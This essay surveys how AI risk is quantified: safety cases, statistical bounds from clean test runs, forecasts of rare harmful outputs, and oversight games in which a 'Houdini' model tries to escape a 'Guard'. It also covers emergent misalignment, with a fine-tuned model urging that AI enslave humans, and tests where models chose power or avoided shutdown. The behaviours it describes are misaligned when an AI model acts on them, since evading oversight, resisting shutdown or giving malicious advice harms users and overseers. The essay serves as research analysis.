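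Both companies made pessimistic assumptions when deciding whether to apply safeguards. OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers and treated Astra as Critical based on two real targets. Neither company made similarly pessimistic assumptions when deciding whether the safeguards were sufficient. They could, for example, have assumed that some attackers get past every layer and estimated how much damage those attackers could do. OpenAI's unpublished report may contain such an analysis, but outsiders cannot check it.

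Outside organisations did more work on Astra than the reviewers of the LHC's safety had done, since they ran their own tests instead of only reading the company's argument. But they had little time. Apollo had three days, and the AI Security Institute could not finish testing how well people could monitor Astra during long tasks. OpenAI decided which versions of the model the testers received and published their findings in its own document. Nobody outside the company had a say in whether to release the model.

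### Safety cases before training

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the dangers of developing and testing models with these capabilities inside the company were growing. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), the company was also rewriting its whole safety policy. In September it proposed requiring a safety case before a frontier training run.

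*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case starts with a claim, such as "this model cannot cause a major cyberattack from inside our laboratory", divides it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each. Older industries have used safety cases for decades. In Britain, offshore oil platform operators have had to submit them to a regulator since the 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people.

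The main benefit of writing the argument down is that a critic can find its weakest step. A list of test scores does not show how the scores are supposed to establish safety. In the physicists' 1946 report, anyone who doubted the 2-barn cross section could see exactly which conclusion depended on it.

A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft with a safety case, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. An official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, because it had flown for decades, and had missed the danger that destroyed it. The physicist who called CERN's reviews "a foregone conclusion" was describing the same temptation to assume safety, although CERN's conclusion seems to have been right.

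Asking for the argument before training makes it harder to write. Feakins and colleagues' definition concerns a system that is about to be deployed, which its makers can already test. Before a training run, the developer has to forecast the model's abilities from earlier models, and developers do not forecast particular abilities well. A more promising argument would depend less on these forecasts. It could assume a very capable and badly behaved model and try to show that the computers running it would contain it, much as Giddings and Mangano assumed a stable black hole and calculated what it would do to the Earth. For Astra, OpenAI had already tightened the isolation of its training systems and begun monitoring every use in which the model could operate other software. The safety case would have to prove that such measures would hold against a model that finds new flaws in well-protected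 software.

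## Turning test results into probabilities

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI put a probability on severe harm in its September 2026 judgment, although test results can be used to calculate one. Statisticians have long known how to calculate an upper limit on the failure rate from a series of tests with no failures, and in 2025 researchers proposed two more ambitious calculations for AI. All three methods use only a system's behavior and require no theory of what causes it.

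### What a clean run proves

Suppose a system fails with probability p each time somebody uses it. If the uses are independent, the chance that n tests in a row all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher the failure rate, the less likely a clean run becomes. To find the highest rate that a clean run leaves plausible, set that chance at 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

The approximation works because (1 − p)ⁿ is very close to e⁻ⁿᵖ when p is small, and e⁻³ is about 0.05. If the true failure rate were above 3/n, the system would pass all n tests less than 5% of the time. Statisticians therefore call 3/n a 95% upper bound. One failure in the n tests raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

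A developer who runs 3,000 tests without a failure can claim a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. If people use the system a million times a day, that limit still allows up to 1,000 failures a day. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but 3,000 tests cannot show that. To bring the limit down to one failure a year at that volume, the developer would need about 1.1 billion tests without a failure.

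The 3/n limit is a weaker kind of bound than the one in the 1946 report on the atmosphere. If the physics was right, the true cross section could not exceed the geometric limit. But even when every assumption holds, a system with a true failure rate above 3/n can pass all n tests by luck. To limit the chance of this to 1 in 1,000, a developer has to use 6.9/n.

Predicting future uses also shows how little a clean run of tests proves. Suppose someone initially considers every failure rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. After n tests without a failure, the chance that the next m uses also have none is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 3,000 clean tests, the chance of getting through another 3,000 uses without a failure is about 50%, and the chance of getting through a day with a million uses is 0.3%. Most developers have reason to start with a more optimistic assumption, but that reason has to come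 from something other than the tests.

### What the rule assumes

The tests must be independent. Three thousand rewordings of one request are closer to one test than to 3,000, because a model that refuses the first will probably refuse the rest.

The tests must also resemble real use. Attackers keep looking for a request that works rather than drawing requests at random. If only one wording in a billion gets past a model's safeguards, random testing will almost certainly miss it, but once somebody posts that wording online, thousands of people can use it the same day. Tests also fail to resemble real use if the model recognises them and behaves differently.

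The limit also holds only if the grader recognises every failure. If the grader misses half the harmful answers, the limit doubles to 6/n. The system must stay the same throughout, so a developer who finds a failure and retrains the model has to start counting again from zero.

### Why engineers gave up on proving very high reliability

Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades before AI developers did. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a flight-control system that may have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for about ten billion hours, on average, before failing. Testers would expect to wait 1.1 million years for the first failure if they ran one copy, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once. To satisfy the 3/n rule, they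 would need three times as much running time without a failure.

Engineers had hoped to save time by extrapolating from the bugs they found and fixed. In an earlier experiment with six programs, the failure rate fell roughly exponentially with each bug removed. Butler and Finelli extended that trend for one of the programs to the required reliability. Its programmers would have had to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one would have taken about 340,000 years of testing.

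In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explained that testing brings diminishing returns because faults that cause frequent errors show up early, and the ones that remain are rare and hard to find. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. After 40 failures in the testing of a command and control system, the total testing time was 22 times the expected wait for the next failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times the expected wait. Each repair can also introduce a new fault, and testers can rule that out only by running the repaired program for a long time. They concluded that nobody had a way to validate very high reliability in systems that depend on complex software.

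Their argument was about whether reliability could be proved, and some of this software may well have been as reliable as its makers wanted. Engineering standards later incorporated the point. The 2010 edition of the international standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing for the most safety-critical software, but *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the standard also acknowledges how hard it is to demonstrate very high reliability that way.

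AI developers have one advantage over the aircraft engineers when tasks are short. Flight software handles ten or more inputs every second, so it has to process an enormous number of them without failing. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system with one input a month, each testable in a tenth of a second, would need only 16 days of testing to meet the same target. A chatbot that answers short questions is somewhat similar, because a developer can run many copies at once. The advantage disappears for long tasks. If each of the 1.1 billion clean tests in the earlier example took an hour, they would take about 125,000 years of running time in total, divided among however many copies the developer could run.

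### Using near misses

The 3/n rule counts only passes and failures, so it ignores how likely a model was to fail each test. Two models might each refuse the same 1,000 dangerous requests, even though one had a one-in-a-thousand chance of answering some of them and the other had a one-in-a-trillion chance. The rule gives both models the same upper limit on their failure rate.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used this missing information. Most of them worked at Anthropic. A language model writes by picking each next piece of text at random, according to probabilities that it calculates, so the same request can produce a refusal nine times and a harmful answer the tenth. They call the chance that a particular request, or query, produces a particular behaviour its elicitation probability. (This has nothing to do with how hard the testers tried,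 which is the usual meaning of elicitation in AI testing.)

A tester who specifies one harmful sentence can calculate its exact probability by multiplying the model's probabilities for each successive piece of it. The tester doesn't have to wait for the model to write the sentence, so they can measure even a one-in-a-trillion chance.

Most of the danger in a large deployment comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities of a dangerous response. Let Q(n) be the probability that only one query in n exceeds. A test with 1,000 queries reveals Q(100) and Q(1,000), but a developer who expects a million queries needs Q(1,000,000), which the test is too small to measure.

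Hydrologists face a similar task when they use a century of river records to estimate the flood that comes once in 500 years. They use extreme-value statistics, which shows that, under fairly general conditions, the far end of a distribution takes one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assumed the shape named after the mathematician Emil Gumbel. They converted each elicitation probability p into a score,

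ψ = −log(−log p),

which rises as p rises. If the scores have a Gumbel tail, then for large n the score that one query in n exceeds lies on a straight line:

log(1/n) = aψ + b.

They found a and b by fitting the line to the ten highest scores in the test, then extended it to larger n.

The result is easier to follow with each probability written as 10 to the power −k. Every time the number of queries grows tenfold, k shrinks by the same proportion. For example, if a test of 1,000 queries gives a Q(100) of one in a million and a Q(1,000) of one in 10,000, k has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. The method then predicts k of about 2.67 for 10,000 queries, 1.78 for 100,000 and 1.19 for a million, or chances of 0.2%, 1.7% and 6.5%. The test would very probably have produced no failures, yet the most dangerous of a million queries would produce one about one time in 15.

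### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained without refusals to write 100,000 queries for each substance. They made forecasts from test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with results from sets of 10,000 to 90,000. As a baseline, they fitted a simpler curve, a log-normal distribution, to all the test queries instead of only the most dangerous ones.

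They reported the average error on a logarithmic scale, which the table converts into the factor by which a typical forecast missed.

| What they forecast | Gumbel method | Log-normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the most dangerous query succeeds | 50 | 250 |
| Share of queries whose chance of success exceeds a set level | 6 to 7 | 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance that at least one query succeeds (from 1,000 test queries) | 20 | 300 |

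For the most dangerous query, 72% of the Gumbel forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true probability. The share rose to 86% when Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to predict the result for 90,000. If the typical error of a factor of 50 describes the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Many of these misses probably involved probabilities so small that the error made no practical difference, since the average gap between the forecast and the true probability was below two percentage points.

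The Gumbel method underestimated the danger in 34% of forecasts, compared with 72% for the log-normal curve. Underestimates are the more serious errors because they can lead a developer to release a model that is more dangerous than it looks.

Checking for a specific sentence is a crude test for harmful help, since a model can word the same instructions in many ways. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment, drawing 100 or 500 answers to each of 10,000 queries and counting those that contained a key term. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would produce a key term more than half the time.

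They also applied the method to misbehaviour that nobody had requested. They wrote 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a business uses to adapt a model to a job such as sales or medical advice. Under each prompt, the model answered multiple-choice questions in which one option gave it more power or kept it from being shut down. The method's typical forecast of how many prompts would lead to that choice was wrong by a factor of 11, while the log-normal forecasts were wrong by a factor of more than 10,000. Jones and colleagues caution that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does when it can act freely.

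### What the forecasts leave out

The method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same source. Jones and colleagues varied the number of queries but not the kind. They suggest that a developer could draw test queries from past conversations or a small public trial, which would work well enough for ordinary users. These queries would not cover attackers who study a model and change their approach, or people who find new uses for it.

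The extrapolation is also longer in practice than in the experiments. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones is a millionfold increase, while the experiments never went beyond a thousandfold. Jones and colleagues argue that this means extending a straight line on a logarithmic plot only slightly further. But when they used the method to choose between two models for generating attacks, it tended to overestimate the danger, and the overestimate grew with the length of the forecast. Overestimating is the safer error, but it shows that the line is not exactly straight, and nobody can tell from the test how it bends further out.

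The forecasts are best estimates without uncertainty ranges, which Jones and colleagues leave for later work. A developer could derive an upper limit from them, but it would depend on the Gumbel assumption, just as the 3/n rule depends on representative tests.

ARC, the Alignment Research Center, rejects this style of reasoning for its own work. Its researchers try never to assume that behaviour they have not seen resembles behaviour they have seen, so they do not treat a low error on 100 random inputs as a reason to assume a low average error. They try to reason from the network's weights instead. Their standard of evidence is stricter than that of ordinary statistics, which accepts a random sample as evidence about the average. It makes more sense for rare, deliberate failures, which random samples are worst at finding.

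### Rating an overseer against a stronger system

The third calculation concerns control of AI systems more capable than the people and machines that supervise them. Many laboratories plan to have trusted, weaker models supervise stronger ones, an approach called scalable oversight. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to calculate how often this approach would work. The physicist Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) wrote the paper with three of his students.

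They treated oversight as a game between a "Guard", which supervises, and a "Houdini", which tries to defeat the supervision. Each model received an Elo rating, the kind that chess players have, for each role. If the Guard's rating is G and the Houdini's is H, then

P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

A Guard with the same rating as its opponent has a 50% chance of winning, and one rated 400 points lower wins one game in 11. Engels and colleagues had a set of language models play every pairing many times, then chose the ratings that best fitted the results.

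They compared these game ratings with each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. They expected the game rating to stay flat while a model is too weak to play, then rise in a straight line with general ability, and finally level off once the model plays as well as the game allows. They tested this on a simple counting game with a known winning strategy and found all three stages.

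The four oversight games gave less tidy results. The last column shows the projected success rate when the supervised system's general rating is 400 points above its first overseer's.

| Game | The overseer's task | What the fitted lines showed | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the one hidden opponent in a group | Both sides improve with ability, the overseer faster | 13.5% |
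| Debate | Choose the right answer after two models argue opposite sides | The judge improves, the debaters do not | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Decide whether a program contains a deliberate flaw | The overseen side starts lower but improves faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Contain an AI in a simulated company, with a third model as referee | Both sides improve, the overseer faster | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% is hardly better than the 50% a judge would get by tossing a coin, so Debate is less of an exception than it looks.

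### Supervising in steps

The projections also allow for oversight in steps, where a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, and that model then becomes the trusted supervisor of the next. Control has to hold at every step, so the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each step. Adding steps narrows the gap between supervisor and supervised model, but it also adds points at which control can fail.

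In the simplest case, both sides gain one game point for every point of general ability. Let A be the gap in general rating between the first overseer and the final system, and let D be the gap between their ratings in the game. With n equal steps,

P(success) = [1 / (1 + 10^((D − A + A/n)/400))]ⁿ.

If A = 800 and D = 200, an overseer as generally capable as the final system would be 600 points ahead of it in the game. If the first overseer supervises the final system directly, it succeeds 24% of the time. The chance of success rises to 58% with two steps and peaks at 68% with four, and a fifth step lowers it slightly. If D is larger than A, the overseer would be at a disadvantage even against a system of its own general ability, and extra steps only add chances to fail.

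The success rates in the table already assume the best number of steps for each game. They fall further as the gap grows, and Engels and his co-authors say in an online summary that the chance of winning drops quickly towards zero beyond about 1,000 points.

### The Compton constant

Engels and colleagues proposed the name "Compton constant" for the probability that humans lose control of an artificial superintelligence, a system much more capable than people. Work of this kind might eventually estimate that probability. The name refers to Arthur Compton's supposed limit on the chance that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere.

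Sources disagree on the number behind the name. Pearl Buck gave slightly under three in a million, Engels and colleagues give three in 100,000 and call the story apocryphal, and The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) gives one in three million.

The constant describes one attempt at control. If a company repeats the attempt at regular intervals τ, each with the same independent chance p of permanent failure, the chance of still being in control after time t is (1 − p)^(t/τ). The "control half-life", the time until that chance falls to 50%, is

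τ × ln(0.5) / ln(1 − p).

With one attempt a year, a 1% risk each time gives a half-life of 69 years, a 10% risk gives 6.6 years, and a 90% risk gives less than four months. Fewer attempts would lengthen the half-life, and Engels and colleagues point out that sensible policy could therefore reduce the overall danger even if the risk per attempt stayed the same.

In May 2025 Tegmark told The Guardian that he had done calculations like Compton's and found a 90% probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. The paper's conclusion presents the Compton constant as something for future work to estimate, in more realistic settings than games. Its closest figures are the failure rates for Backdoor Code and Wargames at a 400-point gap, which are 90.0% and 90.6%. To get from those to a forecast for superintelligence, one has to assume that:

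- the superintelligence will be at least 400 points above the best trusted overseer;
- the fitted lines continue that far;
- real control resembles the games the overseers lose most often;
- the superintelligence will try to escape;
- nothing else, such as isolated computers or human staff, would stop it.

The paper's constant also concerns a different event from the 90% in The Guardian. It refers to loss of control, which need not lead to the existential threat that the 90% concerned.

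### Tegmark's case, and the case against

Tegmark wants AI companies to be required to produce a number, and his argument does not depend on 90% being right. He told The Guardian that it was not enough for them to say "we feel good about it". Regulators in other dangerous industries already use numerical limits. The online summary cites American limits of one fatality per 100,000 flight hours for civilian aircraft and one damaged reactor core per 10,000 years of operation. Tegmark also thinks that if several companies calculated the constant and broadly agreed, governments would find the political will for common safety rules.

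He has since backed a stronger demand, a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit he co-founded, called for the ban. The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence* introduces a debate on the proposal between Tegmark and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, who opposed it. Such a ban would require an agreed way to show that a system is safe, and a calculation of its risk would be an obvious candidate.

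The physicists' numbers were trustworthy because Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had reasons, independent of any bomb test, to believe that nuclei cannot react more often than they touch and that hot electrons must radiate. Those reasons let them extrapolate to 10 MeV. Engels and colleagues fitted a line to game results and have no reason to expect it to continue. Under their own model, the line should eventually level off, but their projections assume that it does not.

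They also soon extrapolated beyond their data. The models they list had general ratings between 1,103 and 1,377, a range of 274 points, so no game between them had a 400-point gap. The physicists also extrapolated beyond experiment, but they could say which quantity might be wrong and how large the error would have to be to change the answer.

The games partly measure skills other than deception. In Backdoor Code, more capable models wrote more programs that met the rules' requirements for working code, but the overseer was no worse at catching the programs that qualified. A rise in that rating therefore mostly reflects better programming. Engels and colleagues also acknowledge that they told the models to be deceptive instead of training them to be, that they tested only single steps of oversight, and that mistakes in a real chain of steps might compound. The formula for several steps multiplies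 the probabilities for each step as if they were independent.

Some of the assumptions are pessimistic, such as that the system will always try to escape. This is like assuming that a dangerous particle always survives long enough to do harm, and it would suit an upper bound. But other assumptions are optimistic, so the result is neither a bound nor a good best estimate. For the same gap, the figure ranges from 9.4% to 51.7% depending on the game, and nobody knows which game is most like supervising a superintelligence.

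Even without a forecast for superintelligence, the approach is still useful because it lets a developer investigate whether overseers or the systems they supervise gain more from general improvement under a given method of supervision. Researchers can also easily test the straight lines by predicting how newer models will do in the same games and then having them play. Jones and colleagues ran a similar kind of check on their own method.

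*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) takes a different approach, which it describes as complementary to that of Engels and colleagues. It offers a protocol, based partly on conformal methods, that has a formal guarantee and is meant for use while a system is running. Conformal methods use past cases with known outcomes to set a threshold, such as how suspicious an action must look before a monitor blocks it, so that the error rate on new cases stays below a chosen level. In their basic form, they need no theory of the model and no assumption about the shape of a curve. But they assume new cases are like the old ones, as if all the cases had been shuffled together, and a system much stronger than any before it would be a new kind of case.

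In September 2026, sixteen months after Tegmark's appeal, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reported that there was still no scientific way to determine the odds of AI killing off humanity. Some people who gave figures for the odds of doom meant extinction, while others meant the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control.

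## Surprise capabilities compared with Castle Bravo's error

AI developers can make one kind of forecast that has worked well over a very long range. A language model's loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the piece of text that actually came next. A model that always gives the right piece a 50% chance has a loss of 0.69, and one that gives it 25% has a loss of 1.39. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to models that already exist, that predicts how the loss will fall with more training. The one in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) is

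L(C) = aC^b + c,

where C is the compute, or the number of arithmetic operations spent on training. The exponent b is negative, so the loss falls as compute grows. The constant c is a floor that no amount of compute removes, because text is never fully predictable. If b were −0.1, each tenfold increase in compute would remove about a fifth of the loss above the floor.

OpenAI fitted this curve to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute and used it to predict GPT-4's final loss. It made the prediction shortly after training started, without using any partial results, and the actual loss matched it closely. The designers of Castle Bravo extrapolated over a far shorter range, and their yield prediction was off by a factor of 2.5.

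But the loss is an average over all kinds of text. Three-digit sums are a tiny part of that text, so a model could go from never solving them to always solving them with almost no change in its loss. OpenAI therefore also tried to forecast an ability directly, using a set of short programming exercises called HumanEval. It found that the average of −log(pass rate) fell roughly as αC^(−k), where C is the training compute and α and k are positive constants, and it recorded its predictions for GPT-4 before training finished. It left out the 15 hardest exercises and divided the rest into six levels of difficulty. The forecast for the third-easiest level was very accurate, and the others were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest level.

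This method works only if every smaller model solves each exercise at least occasionally, because nobody can estimate a pass rate that is practically zero. It therefore cannot forecast abilities that the smaller models lack, which matter most for safety.

### The dispute over sudden abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of such cases. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. The smaller versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020, scored close to zero on a test of two- and three-digit arithmetic, but scores rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² training operations.

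In another case, developers drew the wrong conclusion when scores did not improve with model size. Even the largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing on Word in Context, a test that requires judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the network's design was the cause and suggested building a different type. Google later trained PaLM, a model of the same basic type as GPT-3, with about eight times as much compute, and it scored well above chance.

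In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the sudden jumps might come from the way researchers scored the tests. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their case that scores on strict measures such as exact match jump while the underlying probabilities improve smoothly. Suppose a task takes ten steps, a model gets each step right with probability q, and the scorer gives no credit for a partly correct answer. The score is then q¹⁰. As q rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.8, the score rises from 0.1% to only 11%. It reaches 60% when q is 0.95 and 90% when q is 0.99, so someone who recorded only the final score would see little change followed by a sudden jump.

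Wei and colleagues had raised this possibility themselves. For six of the tasks, they found that the loss on the right answers improved even while scores stayed near chance. They thought this explanation was incomplete, because scores on some multiple-choice tests also jumped and the smoother measure did not predict the scale at which a jump would come.

A smooth measure helps a safety assessment only if the assessors already have the right task in mind and know its steps. The final score also matters, because a ten-step attack on a computer network does little damage if it usually fails at the fourth step. The danger can therefore rise abruptly even if skill at each step grows smoothly.

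The dispute has since narrowed to how well anyone can forecast particular abilities. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) reports two partial successes. Some researchers claimed they could predict abilities once a model's loss had fallen below a certain level, and others that trends became clearer when they combined dozens of tests. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) concludes that the choice of measure can reduce or worsen the problem, but that extrapolating to particular tasks remains difficult even with a carefully chosen measure. Training after the main run also makes forecasting harder. According to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), it often brings out a model's latent abilities, so models that used similar amounts of compute can perform very differently.

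### Insecure code and the overlooked reaction

Surprises can also involve a model's behaviour. In February 2025 Jan Betley of the non-profit Truthful AI and his colleagues reported what happened when they fine-tuned finished models, training them a little further on a narrow task. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes the work. The models included GPT-4o, which then powered most versions of ChatGPT. Betley's group gave them 6,000 examples of programming requests, such as one for a function that copies a file, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The examples never labelled the code as insecure.

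The model learned to write insecure code, as the group expected. The group was also studying how much models can report about themselves, so they asked it to rate its own alignment, and it gave itself 40 out of 100. When they asked it for a napalm recipe, it refused. It gave alarming answers only to harmless, open questions. It said that AI should enslave humans, and it suggested that a woman tired of her husband feed him antifreeze. It gave such answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. The original GPT-4o almost never did. The group called the effect emergent misalignment.

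The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* describes two control models. One was fine-tuned on secure code for the same requests. The other was trained on the same insecure answers, but the users in its examples had asked for insecure code for teaching purposes. Neither showed misalignment. The insecure code therefore caused misalignment only when it came without a good reason, which rules out the simplest explanation, that training on any bad code makes a model misaligned.

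Betley called it "a totally accidental finding". Before publishing, the group asked AI safety researchers to rate how surprising various possible results would be, and the researchers rated the actual results as highly surprising. These ratings are better evidence than a later recollection of being surprised, but weaker evidence than a forecast written down beforehand.

The case resembles the usual account of Bravo, in which the designers treated lithium-7 as inert. Betley's group expected the training data to affect how the model wrote code, but the data also acted through a pathway that nobody had accounted for. Physicists had good measurements of the lithium-7 reaction within months of the test, whereas researchers have studied emergent misalignment for a year and a half and still disagree about its mechanism.

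Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, traced the effect to characters that a model learns from its original training text. Because they work at OpenAI, they could examine GPT-4o's internal activity, which they broke into 2.1 million features. They picked out the thousand that had strengthened most in the misaligned models and raised or lowered each one. The feature with the strongest influence responded to toxic characters. Raising it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and lowering it suppressed the misbehaviour in the fine-tuned versions. They also produced emergent misalignment with wrong advice on health, law and car maintenance, among other subjects.

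Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that the model adopts an evil character. They measured how close each of 822 test prompts was to the fine-tuning examples in the original model's internal representation. The fine-tuned model tended to give more malicious answers to closer prompts, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice over 12 combinations of model and data. Rewriting the same examples in a different format, such as putting medical advice into computer code, cut the misalignment by about half.

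Li and colleagues conclude that the effect is predictable. Their distance measure shows, before any fine-tuning, which prompts will be worst affected. The figure of −0.73 makes the measure look somewhat better than it is, because they averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer of the network that gave the best result. A developer also cannot use the measure to find out that an unremarkable set of examples will make a model malicious in the first place. Li's group could look for a pattern in the damage because Betley's group had already discovered the damage.

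It is also uncertain how often the effect appears. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 openly available models, and mostly in very large ones. The models usually learned the intended task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early avoided the problem in most cases and kept over 90% of the gain on the task. Li and colleagues found clear effects in moderately sized models trained mostly on bad advice. The results probably differ because the effect depends heavily on the training examples.

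### One model, two scores

A different kind of error occurs when a test brings out only part of what a model can do. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple turn-based games without instructions, so players must work out the rules and goal by trial and error. People can solve all of them, and the score compares the number of actions a model takes with the number people need. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two sets of results from September 2026. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, is unrelated to the Alignment Research Center (ARC).

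The two sets differ in the harness, the software that passes information between the model and the game. With the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the record when it grows too long.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
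| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Standard harness, Astra's score depended greatly on how much it reasoned, and oddly it was twice as high with no reasoning as with a little. With the other harness, the reasoning setting hardly mattered. The best run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

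The size of this gap was partly foreseeable by September. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examined why GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly on these games. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters, so Sol had to work out each game afresh at every turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the record, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra later confirmed that the harness matters a great deal.

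Many news reports then compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's did not. Part of the apparent leap between the models therefore came from the change of harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the site had made the same comparison.

ARC Prize defends its Standard harness as a way to compare companies' models on equal terms, which is reasonable. But a safety assessment has to account for attackers, who will use whatever software works best. A developer that had set a capability threshold at 80% on a dangerous task and tested with something like the Standard harness would have classed Astra as safely below the threshold.

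This error is closer to the explanation of Bravo that Bates and Chadwick prefer, in which the fuel was easier to compress than expected. The designers were right about what the bomb contained, but the conditions inside it released more of the fuel's energy than they had predicted. Similarly, the harness let Astra use more of its capabilities without changing its weights.

ARC Prize, which designed the benchmark, also wrongly predicted the abilities themselves. Before launch, it expected that AI systems might solve the games but would need many more actions than people. With the Provider Adapter harness and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the typical human player on 96% of the levels.

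### The cyber trend lines

The AI Security Institute follows a trend directly. Its staff estimate how long a human expert would need for each task in a set of hacking exercises, and for over a third of the tasks they timed experts at work. For each model they then find the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, known as its time horizon. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, had a time horizon of 16 minutes. They fit an exponential curve to the best models of each period:

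h(t) = h₀ × 2^(t/d),

where h₀ is the starting horizon, t is the time since then and d is the doubling time.

AISI estimated in November 2025 that AI models' cyber time horizons were doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 that they were doubling every 4.7 months. Over a year, these rates imply horizons 2.8 and 5.9 times as long. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded both trends. AISI could not tell whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

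Bravo's designers were in a similar position when they corrected for an unexplained error in their Ivy Mike calculation. The Institute's revision from 8 months to 4.7 also corrected a curve with no theory behind it, and the next models exceeded the revised curve within three months. In both cases the forecasters knew the size of the last error and had to hope that its cause would act the same way again. The cases differ in that the Institute presented its curve as a description of past results, "not a future prediction, nor a fixed law", and made no decision comparable to leaving the people of Rongelap where they were.

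The measurements also understate what the models could do. To keep results comparable over time, the Institute allowed each attempt 2.5 million tokens, or pieces of text, and used a simple harness. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it allowed up to 100 million tokens and found that models would probably have improved with more. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower, a simulated network that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

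The new models also came close to the limit of the test. The longest exercise would take an expert about 12 hours, and only six would take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, so the test could only set a lower bound on its ability. The Institute could not establish the models' true time horizons, whereas instruments could measure how far Bravo had exceeded its forecast.

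### Bravo in arguments about AI

Some writers on AI risk use Bravo as a warning. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026), the text of a talk given in January, opens with it. Michael Nielsen is a physicist who once worked at Los Alamos and knew Stirling Colgate, the head of Bravo's diagnostic team. He tells the usual lithium-7 story as a case where outstanding scientists failed to anticipate a deadly possibility "latent in nature", and says he is glad that they got the lithium reaction wrong and the nitrogen calculation right.

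Nielsen mainly fears that a superintelligent AI would discover many such possibilities far faster than society could defend against them. He therefore thinks controlling the AI itself would solve only a small part of the problem, just as making one box of matches safe would do little about fire.

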